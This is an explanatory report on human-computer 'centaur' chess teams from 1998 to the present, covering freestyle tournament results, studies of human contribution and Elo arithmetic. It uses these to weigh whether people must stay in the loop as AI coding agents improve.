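# Human-computer chess teams and whether people must stay in the loop in other skilled work

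## What centaur chess was and what is in dispute

Centaur chess is chess in which a person plays with a computer's help and makes the final decision on each move. The Russian grandmaster Garry Kasparov introduced it in 1998, a year after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In the following decade a person with a program could beat both the best people and the best programs. Then the programs improved until the person's help made no difference or made the play worse. Few people dispute that outline, but they draw opposite conclusions from it about programmers, doctors and other skilled workers who now work with artificial intelligence.

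One conclusion is that people will be needed in such work only briefly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called the present state of software engineering a "centaur phase". According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), he thinks it may be "very brief", perhaps a few years, before AI systems working alone outdo the best human-led teams. The other conclusion is that people will stay useful for a long time. *Software's Centaur Era* (2026) notes that chess players remained useful to computers after Deep Blue's win in 1997, since teams of the two stayed ahead of lone engines long afterwards. It argues that AI could therefore surpass people at writing software without abolishing software jobs, which would disappear only when people had nothing left to contribute. The essay describes that as a far more extreme scenario than most people realise.

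The two camps disagree about how long the precedent lasted. *Software's Centaur Era* describes the centaur period as lasting "decades". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern put it at "barely a decade" in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*. Coey (2026), writing on the economics of AI-assisted work, says the teams had an advantage from 2005 to around 2014. Some of the difference comes from the choice of starting year, but even counting from 1997, the period lasted "decades" only if the teams kept their advantage until about 2017.

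Some people think chess is no guide to other work. A reader of avturchin's post doubted that anyone could generalise from a game with full information and a limited set of moves to all human work. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had made that generalisation in print when they liked it. He has a point about the history, since optimists were the first to apply the centaur idea outside chess, and by 2016 the US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, was speaking of "centaur warfighting". But this doesn't answer the reader's doubt, because who first made the analogy has no bearing on whether it is sound.

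### The 1997 match

Kasparov was world champion when he first played Deep Blue in February 1996. He lost the opening game but won the six-game match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to a passage from David Epstein's book *Range* quoted in O'Nolan's *Centaurs of vibe coding*. Some observers argued that the conditions had favoured the computer. That argument hardly mattered by 2006, because a program on ordinary commercial hardware beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match of this kind since. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) called it his "luck (perhaps my bad luck)" to have held the title in the years when computers caught up.

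### Engines, centaurs and coding agents

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. A classical engine searches by listing the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It gives each final position a numerical score, then works backwards from the scores, assuming each side will pick its best option. Some newer engines take their scores from a neural network, a program that learns its settings from examples or from games against itself, but the strongest still search. An engine also has the rules and the board built in, so its record of where the pieces stand is always accurate.

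In this report, a centaur is a person who plays or works with a computer's help and makes the final decision. In chess, the player formed a plan, entered a few candidate lines, used the engine to check them for blunders, and then chose a move. Often the engine rated two moves as equal, and the player chose between them using their own judgement. The player could also override the engine by replacing its choice with another move. From 2005, freestyle tournaments, which allowed any computer or human help, let whole teams play this way.

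The centaur is one case of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve, correct or choose before a machine's output takes effect. How closely the person is involved varies a good deal. In centaur chess, the human player decides every move. In programming, *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) contrasts developers who inspect every line of code with developers "on the loop", who build and manage the process in which the machines work but don't check individual lines. Morris prefers the latter. People who apply the word "centaur" to software sometimes mean one of these arrangements and sometimes the other, and a person may contribute a lot in one and very little in the other.

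The AI systems that programmers use also differ from chess engines. They are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) review recent chess research in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* and compare these models with engines. Unlike engines, language models are not built around a search through possible moves. A language model has to work out the position from a sequence of symbols and can get it wrong, so researchers must test whether it tracks the position correctly, which an engine is built to do. Its explanation of a move can be fluent but false, or unrelated to how it chose the move. But it can also answer questions, write essays and write programs, whereas an engine only plays chess.

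A coding agent is a language model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. To fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the program's tests, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. Axios describes one such tool, OpenClaw, which works on the user's computer, where it manages files, runs commands and sends messages to colleagues. The same article cites an Anthropic report that found software engineering accounts for nearly half of all AI agent activity, which partly explains why debates about centaur chess so often turn to programmers.

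### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give ½. Suppose A stands 800 points below B. The exponent is 800/400 = 2, ten squared is 100, and E = 1/101, or about 0.0099. The weaker side can expect roughly 1% of the points: in a hundred games, two draws and ninety-eight losses would be a typical result.

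The real gap is about that size. *AI in Chess* (2026), a web compilation from March of that year, rates the leading engine, Stockfish, above 3,700, some 820 points ahead of the best people. That implies a rating near 2,880 for the best person, which is about the highest anyone has ever reached, so the gap to today's leading players is probably a little wider. For a gap of 820 points, the formula gives the person an expected score of 0.9%. These figures are rough because engines are rated mostly on games against other engines and people on games against people, so the two scales line up only approximately. Even if the gap is off by 100 points in either direction, the person's expected score is still below 2%. The compilation rates the best language model of that month at around 1,750, the level of a decent club player.

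### Scoring a team

An 820-point gap settles who wins when a person plays against an engine. It does not by itself settle whether a person can help one. A weaker partner may still notice something that a stronger one misses, and for a time in chess this happened. To keep the questions apart, Ciancarini and Pareschi use two measures that earlier research on human–AI teams had distinguished. Write P for performance on some agreed scale. Then

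Augmentation = P(team) − P(person alone)

Synergy = P(team) − the larger of P(person alone) and P(machine alone)

Augmentation is positive when a person does better with the machine than alone, and synergy is positive only when the team also does better than the machine alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve once the machine is good.

In an invented example, a chess player, an engine and the two together each play 100 games against the same strong opponents, first with an early engine and then with a later one.

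| | Player alone | Engine alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early engine | 40 | 50 | 60 | +20 | +10 |
| Later engine | 40 | 80 | 75 | +35 | −5 |

Over 100 games, the player gains 35 points from the later engine's help, compared with 20 from the earlier engine's, but the later engine would score higher without the player. A player who compares only his own results with and without help will sincerely report that the partnership is working better than ever.

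The second row makes sense because a team's result can differ from the engine's only through what the person adds or changes, which in chess mostly means overriding the engine's moves. If the person accepts every move, the team scores what the engine scores and synergy is zero. As the engine gets stronger, it makes fewer mistakes for the person to correct, but the person can spoil a good move as easily as before. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the person in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". They add that the same person may still be useful at another level, for example in setting the objective, choosing the tools or handling exceptions.

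Centaur chess went from positive to negative synergy. The conference paper *Modeling the Centaur* states that the teams in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best people and the best machines alone, which is positive synergy. *Software's Centaur Era* is optimistic about jobs but accepts that a grandmaster who steers one of today's best engines only weakens it.

To show synergy, a study must measure the person alone, the machine alone and the team on the same task. Researchers often lack one of these measurements. Of 84 recent chess studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, seven dealt with human–AI synergy, and none of the 28 that involved language models tested it directly. The most familiar evidence that AI helps people at work comes from comparing workers who have the tool with workers who don't, which measures only augmentation.

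### Three meanings of "must"

People who say that humans must stay in the loop may mean that humans improve the quality of the result, that some of the work is still left for humans to do, or that a human must be responsible for the result. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

The claim about quality is that the result gets worse if the person leaves. This is a claim of positive synergy, which the three measurements test. Chess bears on this claim more directly than on the other two, because a game has a clear result and the same opponents can face a person, an engine and a team. The answer can change as machines improve. A comparison from one year holds for the machines of that year, and in chess better machines later reversed the result.

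The claim about remaining work is that part of the job is still left for people, either because machines cannot do it or because customers want a person to do it. Coey models the first case. A firm's output depends on tasks that AI can perform and bottleneck tasks that it cannot, and is limited by whichever is scarcer. If coding agents can build a hundred features a month but the staff can work out what customers need for only ten, the firm ships ten useful features. The staff are indispensable even if they never improve a line of code. Chess is an example of the second case, since any phone can now beat the world champion but the public still follows the champion. The blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* says that nobody watches computers play each other, which is a slight exaggeration because engine tournaments have some followers. The evidence for the claim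 about remaining work is wages, hiring and what customers will pay for. Accuracy scores are a poor substitute, because a person can improve a result and still lose the job if the improvement is worth less than the salary.

The claim about responsibility is that someone should answer for the outcome, or hold the power to stop the machine, even where the machine alone would do slightly better. Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, quotes the writer Cory Doctorow on a radiologist who signs off an AI's diagnoses. If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist takes the blame as the "human in the loop", and Doctorow concludes that this is the real job. Blodgett, who has spent many years in the software industry, recognises the pattern from managers who wanted one employee to answer for the work of cheap contractors overseas. Signing off gives a patient someone to sue, but the person who signs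 has no control without the time and skill to find the errors and the authority to act on them. Researchers can measure whether people in that position do find errors, and courts and legislatures decide who is liable. Who ought to have the last word is partly a moral and political question that no tournament result could answer.

Amodei's forecast, as Axios reports it, is about how soon AI systems alone will outperform the best teams of people and AI. *Software's Centaur Era* is about jobs, but the evidence it takes from chess is also about performance, since it is that teams kept beating engines after 1997. If coding agents soon outperform every team that includes a programmer, Amodei will have been right and the chess evidence will no longer support the paper's case. Programmers might still keep their jobs, as chess professionals have, but the reason would have to be the work that remains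 or the need for someone to take responsibility for the code.

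## How human-computer teams came to win at chess, 1998 to 2008

Kasparov played the first centaur match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game, an identical PC, the engine Fritz 5 and a database of past games. The six-game match ended 3–3, and Kasparov won a playoff with about five minutes per player. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov said the León match was closer because the engine cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

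Kasparov struggled to use the engine within the hour he had for each game. He ran short of time in the first game, probably because he consulted it too much, according to Crowther (1998), in *The Week in Chess 188*. On the second day he waited several minutes for it to analyze a position, then gave up and moved by intuition. He relied on it late in the fifth game, which is probably why he lost rather than drew. Crowther doubted that the format could ever be more than an interesting exhibition, and Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, a newspaper column, called the match "utterly futile".

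The organisers repeated the León event in 1999, when Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. Both men used identical hardware and were free to choose their own engines. Speelman (1999) wrote in *Chess* that he had never seen anyone operate the database program as fast as Anand, whereas Karpov reportedly preferred to study his opponents' games on paper. But Anand was also the stronger player by then, so the score doesn't show how much his computer skills helped. The León matches also set one human-computer team against another, so they couldn't show whether either team would have beaten an engine playing alone.

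### The freestyle tournaments

That comparison became possible in 2005, when a new online tournament series opened to any person or computer. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for the series, the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* (CSS) ran it, and the games took place on a server belonging to ChessBase, the company that sells Fritz. Eight PAL/CSS tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could consult engines, databases, books and grandmasters, play in teams, or leave an engine to play by itself.

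ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes the first event. Its qualifier drew 48 entrants from twenty countries. The best joined titled players and leading computer teams in an eight-round main tournament, from which eight entrants advanced to four-game knockout matches. Each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, and the overall winner received $10,000.

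The favourite was Hydra, a chess supercomputer that PAL itself was funding. A 16-processor version played without human help and scored 3½ out of 8, while a 32-processor version, with some human intervention, scored 4. Neither reached the quarter-finals. The Hydra team said it had installed the larger version's software only two days before the event and had not fully tested it. Later the same month the 32-processor machine beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½–½.

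ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only engine playing alone at that stage lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a weaker machine. ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

In the next tournament, in the spring of 2006, engines playing alone did better than centaurs. Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess who played in the series, reported in *Freestyle tournament* (2006) that there were 146 entrants, of whom nearly 100 played as centaurs and 24 let an engine play alone throughout. An engine called Rybka, playing alone on an ordinary PC, won the main tournament with 7½ out of 8. Four engines and four centaurs reached the final, or about one in six of the engines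 playing alone and one in twenty-five of the centaurs. Only two of about thirty titled players qualified. Hydra, now with 64 processors, won the final by a full point.

Nickel suspected that the shorter time limit was the cause. The organisers had cut it to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and even a grandmaster needs time to find a plan that is not too risky against a computer. For the third tournament, the organisers went back to the 2005 time limit, and a centaur team won.

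| Tournament | Year | Winner | Who was playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2005 | ZackS | Two American amateurs with engines |
| 2 | 2006 | Zor_champ | Hydra alone |
| 3 | 2006 | Rajlich | Rybka's programmer, a grandmaster and an international master, with engines |
| 4 | 2006 | Xakru | Two Czech correspondence players with engines |
| 5 | 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish club player, with engines |
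| 6 | 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich with engines |
| 7 | 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams of England with engines |
| 8 | 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio of Italy with engines |

Centaurs won seven of the eight titles, but that overstates their edge because they also made up much of the field. The fourth tournament gives a fairer comparison. Nielsen, who finished second, estimated that engines playing alone had made up 30% to 50% of the preliminary field, yet they took only two of the ten places in the final (Nickel, 2006, *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*). Still, the margin was thin, since one of those two engines would have tied for first place if it had won its last game instead of losing it. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing alone, won the preliminary of the sixth tournament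 in 2007 ahead of more than a hundred entrants. The machine then came sixth in the final.

There is decent evidence that teams did better than either people or computers alone at the slower time limits, but no sign that a person was indispensable. *Modeling the Centaur* states that the teams outperformed the best machines in these years, which is true of most of the finals but not of the one Hydra won.

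### How two amateurs won in 2005

The first champion, ZackS, was a team of two men from New Hampshire, Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator, and Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old school sports coach. Cramton was rated 1685 on the American scale and Stephen a little under 1400. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. In ordinary chess, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent will score about 0.3% of the points.

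ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, finishing a point ahead of the field both times. In the knockout rounds they beat Jörg Blauert, an international master, then Kosyrev, and in the final Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who was working with another strong player. All three opponents had computers. Spectators assumed that a grandmaster was secretly helping ZackS, and many guessed it was Kasparov. He denied it, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

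Their equipment was ordinary. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the two men list three home computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father. They relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, to a lesser extent on Junior 7 and Gambit Tiger, and on tables that give perfect play once only five pieces remain. To choose a move, they first picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Stephen and Cramton then divided the lines between them to analyse. When one of them found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

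ZackS used this method in the final. After two draws, they had White in the third game and switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games on the server. On move 16 they advanced a pawn in a position that opening books rated as fine for Black, because White had usually retreated a bishop there. Stephen had found the advance in a correspondence game from a few months earlier. At move 16, he and Cramton had more time on their clock than they had started with, while Dobrov was already using up his.

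On move 23, nearly every engine ranked the same quiet pawn move first. Stephen and Cramton instead moved their queen to drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square, and made the pawn move on the next turn. A few moves later, Fritz 8 still rated Black slightly better. Dobrov resigned on move 58, and a draw in the fourth game gave ZackS the match by 2½–1½. Stephen and Cramton had overridden the engines only by making a small change in the order of moves, and the win doesn't prove that the engines' choice would have been worse.

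### What the person contributed

Accounts of ZackS and other successful teams describe much the same work, and each part helped because of some weakness in the engines of the time.

The work began with the opening. An engine usually took its first moves from a book, a stored list of moves drawn largely from earlier games, instead of calculating them. If the book was wrong or out of date, the engine could follow it into a bad position before calculating anything. A person could look for such errors in advance, as Stephen did, or steer towards positions that an opponent's engine handled badly. Before the fourth tournament's final, Nielsen spent a long time predicting which openings he would meet. Engine operators prepared too, and one finalist's book often ran to about 25 moves.

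Once the game had left the opening book, the person compared engines. Programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, giving a value to each piece and to features such as an exposed king. They chose different values, so two engines could give quite different scores to the same position. A person who knew that a program overrated attacks could discount its score in an attacking position. When the engines' assessments differed, the person also had reason to spend more time on the position. Cramton and Stephen counted their knowledge of each engine's tendencies among their main strengths, and the Czech winners of the fourth tournament described their own strengths in similar terms.

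The person also decided where the engines should search. The number of possible lines multiplies with every move, so an engine searching alone spends much of its time on lines that will never be played. Hydra searched to an average depth of about 18 plies, where a ply is one move by one side. If a person enters six plies of a promising line and restarts the search from there, an 18-ply search reaches 24 plies from the actual position. If each extra ply triples the work, the engine would need 3⁶ = 729 times as long to reach that depth alone, but the person's shortcut works only if the six plies are the right ones.

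Nielsen set up two copies of Rybka. The copy on the faster computer searched for the single best line, while the other listed the best two, three or four. If the second-best move scored far below the best, the reply was forced, and he could follow the line further without checking many alternatives.

This kind of guidance could do more when players had days for each move instead of minutes. Nickel played Hydra by correspondence with help from other programs. He won both games of a six-month match against an older version, then drew a five-month game against the 32-processor version that had easily beaten Adams. Three games are a small sample, but Nickel's own skill is unlikely to explain the results, because his rating at ordinary chess never rose above 2128, hundreds of points below Adams's.

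The last part of the work was to recognise positions that the engines misjudged. An engine's score for a position doesn't reflect a serious setback just beyond the depth of its search. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect, and ZackS considered it the main weakness of nearly all engines. A person might know from general principles that a trapped bishop or a weak pawn would matter thirty moves later, even though no search could reach that far.

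ChessBase's example is Kosyrev's quarter-final win against an unaided engine. On move 17 the engine fixed its pawns on squares that shut in its own bishop. By move 40 the players had exchanged most of the other pieces, and Kosyrev won the ending. ChessBase's commentator suggested that only human planning could have foreseen this so far ahead, but also reported that Kosyrev offered a draw on move 18. Kosyrev may have understood that the bishop was bad, but given that offer he can hardly have been sure that he was winning.

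People also made errors of their own. In the third tournament, a Dutch correspondence player twice entered the wrong move with his mouse, and in the final of the fourth, Blauert kept running short of time. In *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, Nickel (2006) blamed human failure for many of that tournament's mistakes, but he thought the players' positional ideas had decided the games more than their hardware did.

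### Kasparov's rule about process

The ZackS result became famous through the lesson Kasparov drew from it in 2010. He wrote that a "weak human + machine + better process" beat a powerful computer working by itself. He found it even more striking that the same combination beat a strong player who also had a machine but followed a worse process.

The only evidence for this as a general rule is one team's win in one tournament. The other three semi-finalists in that tournament were all grandmasters, which suggests that strong players with computers usually did better than weak ones. The following year's results don't settle the matter, because titled players did badly in the spring but a team with a grandmaster won in July.

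Luck may have decided whether ZackS came first, but it is unlikely to explain how they did so well in two tournaments. They won only one of the four games in the final, and against Blauert they reached a position that they thought was probably lost. But they had scored 12½ out of 15 in the earlier stages, and they returned for the fourth tournament under the name Elissa and shared third place.

Secrecy probably helped too. Stephen and Cramton stayed anonymous so that opponents would take them seriously. They could look up Dobrov's usual openings in a database, while he didn't know who they were. This advantage was limited, because Dobrov had seen enough of their play to prepare for the first game of the final.

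The phrase "weak human" is the least accurate part of the formula. Stephen told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. Though weak at chess, he was very experienced at playing with engines, which was the skill the tournament tested. Kasparov acknowledged this skill when he praised the pair for "coaching" their computers, but the formula omits it. A reader who knows only the formula might think that a good procedure can replace expertise, when in this case the procedure depended on expertise of an unusual kind. Nielsen, himself a club player, believed that success required a team with no weakness in hardware, openings, practice with engines or understanding of chess. He doubted that he would have had much chance in the fourth final without the faster computer that Rybka's programmer lent him.

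### Did the teams play better moves?

Tournament results depend on pairings and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan analysed the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he collected 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by computers from the same years, each containing at least 100 moves. About half of the computer performances came from international computer competitions and the rest from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, which searched every position to a depth of 19. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3, which might have favoured the freestyle teams because many of them had played with older versions of Rybka.

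Regan used three measures. The first was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice. The second was the average error per move:

Average error = (1/N) × Σ (value of Stockfish's best move − value of the move played)

N is the number of moves, and the values are in pawns. The third measure scaled each error according to how lopsided the position already was, because players make larger errors when they are well ahead or well behind. Regan left out positions where one side led by more than three pawns.

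If freestyle entrants and computers had played equally well, each would have filled about half of the top places. In the ranking by matching, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the rankings by both kinds of average error, they took slightly fewer than half.

The two findings are compatible because a player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still have a larger average error. In a hypothetical example, one player matches Stockfish on 90 moves out of 100 and loses half a pawn on each of the other 10, for an average error of 0.05 pawns per move. Another matches on only 80 but loses a fifth of a pawn on each of the other 20, for an average of 0.04.

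The large lead in matching may reflect how teams chose moves more than how good the moves were. A team that compares several engines tends to play moves the engines agree on, and a later engine is likely to agree too. If a person found a better move than Stockfish's, the measures would count it as a failure to match and probably as an error. The comparison of errors has a different problem, which is unequal time limits. The CEGT matches kept freestyle from breaking even, but the engines in those matches had two hours for their first 40 moves, while most freestyle players whose time limits are known had about an hour for the whole game.

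The study also can't isolate what the people added, because Regan compared tournaments and the PAL/CSS performances include those of engines that entered alone. It makes it hard to argue that freestyle teams were simply sloppier than engines, but it doesn't establish that they played better.

### Whether chess skill predicted success

Kasparov's rule also implies that being good at chess should matter less once everyone has an engine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* by comparing the same players' results in conventional, centaur and engine games. In engine games, people chose and tuned the program beforehand but did not pick the moves. From the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, they identified 112 participants who belonged to the international chess federation, FIDE.

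In conventional games, a player rated about 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In 905 centaur games, a higher rating did not make a player more likely to win, and the same difference reduced the chance of losing by only about two percentage points. Draws rose from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

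People still differed in how well they did. Players who had scored one standard deviation higher in earlier centaur games were about 7.6 percentage points more likely to win later ones. Those earlier scores had no clear relation to players' ordinary ratings. Krakowski and colleagues infer that working with an engine is a separate skill, which fits what Stephen and Nielsen said about themselves.

The findings held when the researchers looked only at 2005 to 2008, when centaur chess was new and many strong players took part. This check matters because the average rating in centaur games fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014, and a loss of strong players could have left too narrow a range of ratings to show an effect.

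The study compares centaurs only with other centaurs, so it shows which people did well with an engine but not whether they did better than an engine alone. The sample also leaves out anyone who wasn't a FIDE member, which may exclude Stephen and Cramton, whose published ratings were American. A good record in past centaur games could also partly reflect a better computer. Krakowski and colleagues accounted for the engines' ratings in some of their tests, but they don't list hardware among their control variables, and Nielsen thought he could not have done without his.

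## How chess engines came to need no human help

Engines kept improving after the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008. Rybka 3, released that August, was rated about 3,050. Six years later Stockfish 5 was rated 3,290, according to the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* By early 2015 another engine, Komodo 8, was close to 3,300 on several lists, according to *The New Chess World Champion*. Stockfish has since passed 3,700.

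| Year | Engine | Approximate rating | Expected score of Rybka 3 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Rybka 3 | 3,050 | 50% |
| 2014 | Stockfish 5 | 3,290 | 20% |
| 2015 | Komodo 8 | 3,300 | 19% |
| 2026 | Stockfish | 3,700 | 2% |

The last column applies the Elo formula to the ratings, but the results are rough because rating lists differ in their opponents and hardware. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts modern Stockfish at about 3,653, some 50 points below the table's figure. The trend is far larger than any such discrepancy. To improve on the best engine, a person had to find mistakes in steadily better play.

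### The first reports of a turning point

Tyler Cowen, who had promoted human-computer chess teams, or centaurs, as a model for other work, was also among the first to report that they might no longer have an advantage over engines playing alone. His 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *What are humans still good for?*, drew on a discussion in a forum for users of the Rybka chess engine. Some players there thought that people no longer added anything in ninety-minute games, but still helped when they had a day for each move. Cowen believed that the best teams had been stronger than lone engines in ninety-minute games around 2008, but that this might no longer be true by 2013 or 2014.

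Cowen listed four ways a person could help an engine and considered how stronger engines affected each. A person could direct the search, set traps in an opponent's opening book, or save time by telling the program to make an obvious recapture at once. All three became harder to exploit as programs improved. A person could also notice where engines disagreed and have them analyze those positions again. Cowen thought this might last longer, but the person had to search deeper and deeper to find a serious disagreement, and it became harder to know which engine to trust. Players in the 1990s could say that a certain program misplayed blocked positions, but the best programs of 2013 had few faults that anyone could name.

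This was informed opinion from players, without a count of results to support it, and Cowen himself asked for more systematic tests. Kenneth Regan's analysis of moves, from the same year, is inconclusive. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared the freestyle entrants of 2005 to 2008 with computers from all years, including the five years after the series ended. The entrants still matched Stockfish's choices more often, and their average errors came closer to parity with the computers'. That would be surprising if engines had left the old teams far behind. However, Regan's analysis program rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, so it may have missed the finer improvements in later play.

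The centaur tournaments that Krakowski and colleagues studied ran until 2017, but by 2014 the players' average rating had fallen by more than 500 points. Strong players may have left because they could no longer improve on the engine, or because PAL had stopped paying for prizes. The study can't show whether the later teams still beat engines playing alone. Cowen eventually dropped his caution and wrote that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams, in a passage that Kling quotes in *Computers win the race*.

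### When an override helps

A little algebra explains how a person could go from useful to harmful without getting any worse at chess. Suppose a player replaces the engine's move with another. If the replacement is better, the team gains g, and if it is worse, the team loses l. Both are in expected points, where a win counts as 1. If the player is right with probability p, the average effect of an override is

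p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is positive only when

p > l/(g + l)

If a good override gains g = 0.02 of a point and a bad one loses l = 0.05, the player must be right more than 0.05/0.07 of the time, or about 71%, for overriding to help. A player who is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.008 of a point per override, even though most of the overrides are improvements. It is reasonable to make l larger than g because a strong engine's move is usually close to the best one available, so a better move gains little, while a bad replacement can lose the game.

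The player's hit rate, p, depends on both the player and the engine. In a hypothetical example, a player notices 30% of the engine's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its good moves. The table shows this player's results over 1,000 positions with three engines, using the same values of g and l.

| Engine's errors | Errors corrected | Good moves spoiled | Hit rate | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
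| 200 | 60 | 16 | 79% | +0.40 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 44% | −0.65 |
| 10 | 3 | about 20 | 13% | −0.93 |

The player has the same skill in every row. A better engine leaves fewer errors to catch and slightly more good moves to spoil, so the hit rate drops. This player breaks even when the engine errs in one position out of seven. In practice the decline would probably be steeper, because the errors a strong engine still makes are likely to be hard for people to see.

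More time can offset some of this. If the same player checks each idea for days, and so spoils only one good move in a thousand instead of twenty, the hit rate with the best of these engines rises to about 75%. That is just enough to help, but the player gains only about 0.01 of a point over 1,000 positions. The forum's view that people still helped at a day per move, after they had stopped helping at ninety minutes, is what one would expect from this arithmetic.

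The formula doesn't include the player's overall strength, so a player much weaker than the engine can still help if their mistakes differ from the engine's. Suppose the engine errs in 5 positions out of 100 and the player, choosing alone, errs in 30. If the player's 30 include all of the engine's 5, the player can never correct the engine. If the two sets don't overlap, the player knows a better move in all five. But the player and the engine then disagree in 35 positions, and the player is right in only 5 of them, or 14%. To help, the player needs a sign that identifies those five. In chess the usual sign was a locked pawn structure, which engines had long misjudged.

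### A grandmaster with an old engine

In 2014 two chess enthusiasts, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, arranged a match to find out whether a grandmaster with a weaker engine could match a stronger one. Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, which was rated about 240 points lower. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Stockfish had no opening book, and Naroditsky could try out moves on his computer whenever he liked. He thought he was unlikely to win but would be hard to beat. He lost the first three games and drew the last.

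On ratings alone, Rybka could expect about 0.8 of a point from four games against Stockfish without human help. With a grandmaster it scored slightly less, half a point, but four games are far too few to show whether he helped or hurt, and the organisers didn't have Rybka play a set of games alone for comparison. The match also tested something different from the freestyle tournaments. A grandmaster who can't lift an old engine to the level of a new one might still occasionally improve on the new one's moves. One reader asked in the comments whether a grandmaster with Stockfish could beat Stockfish alone, which is the question that matters for centaurs.

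Naroditsky's notes on the games are more informative than the score because they record what happened when he and Rybka disagreed. In the first game, after losing faith in Rybka, he ignored its advice and closed the side of the board where he had some hope of counterplay. In the second, he rejected the recapture Rybka recommended and later found that Rybka's move would have caused him serious trouble. In the third, Rybka recommended an exchange of knights that would have kept the game about level, but he retreated his knight and soon had a lost position.

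Accepting the engine's move was no safer. Naroditsky "blindly followed" Rybka's first choice on move 15 of the opening game and lost a pawn, which he considered decisive. In the second game, tired after a long defence, he quickly played a move that Rybka had briefly ranked best, and it ruined a position he could probably have drawn.

His one success came in the fourth game, when he overrode Rybka in the opening and chose the King's Indian Defence, a system he knew well but Rybka rated poorly. The pawns soon locked, and neither side could break through. Stockfish continued to show an advantage for White while it moved its pieces back and forth, until the game was drawn under the rule that ends play after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. He gained half a point because he understood something about the position that the strongest engine of the day misjudged.

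### Correspondence chess as a longer test

Correspondence chess was the most likely place to find any remaining human contribution. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, databases and endgame tables. Players send their moves through its web server and usually have 50 days for every ten moves. Most entrants must get through three stages before the world championship final, and this takes four to six years on average, according to *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016), an interview with the Croatian champion Leonardo Ljubicic. Each recent final has had 17 players, who all play each other once, for a total of 136 games.

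Winning margins in the world correspondence chess championship have shrunk. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Scores were much closer in finals played when engines were in general use, as the tables in ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* show.

| Final | Winner | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
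| 5th | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 24th | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
| 28th | Leonardo Ljubicic | 4 |
| 29th | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | Jon Edwards | 2 |

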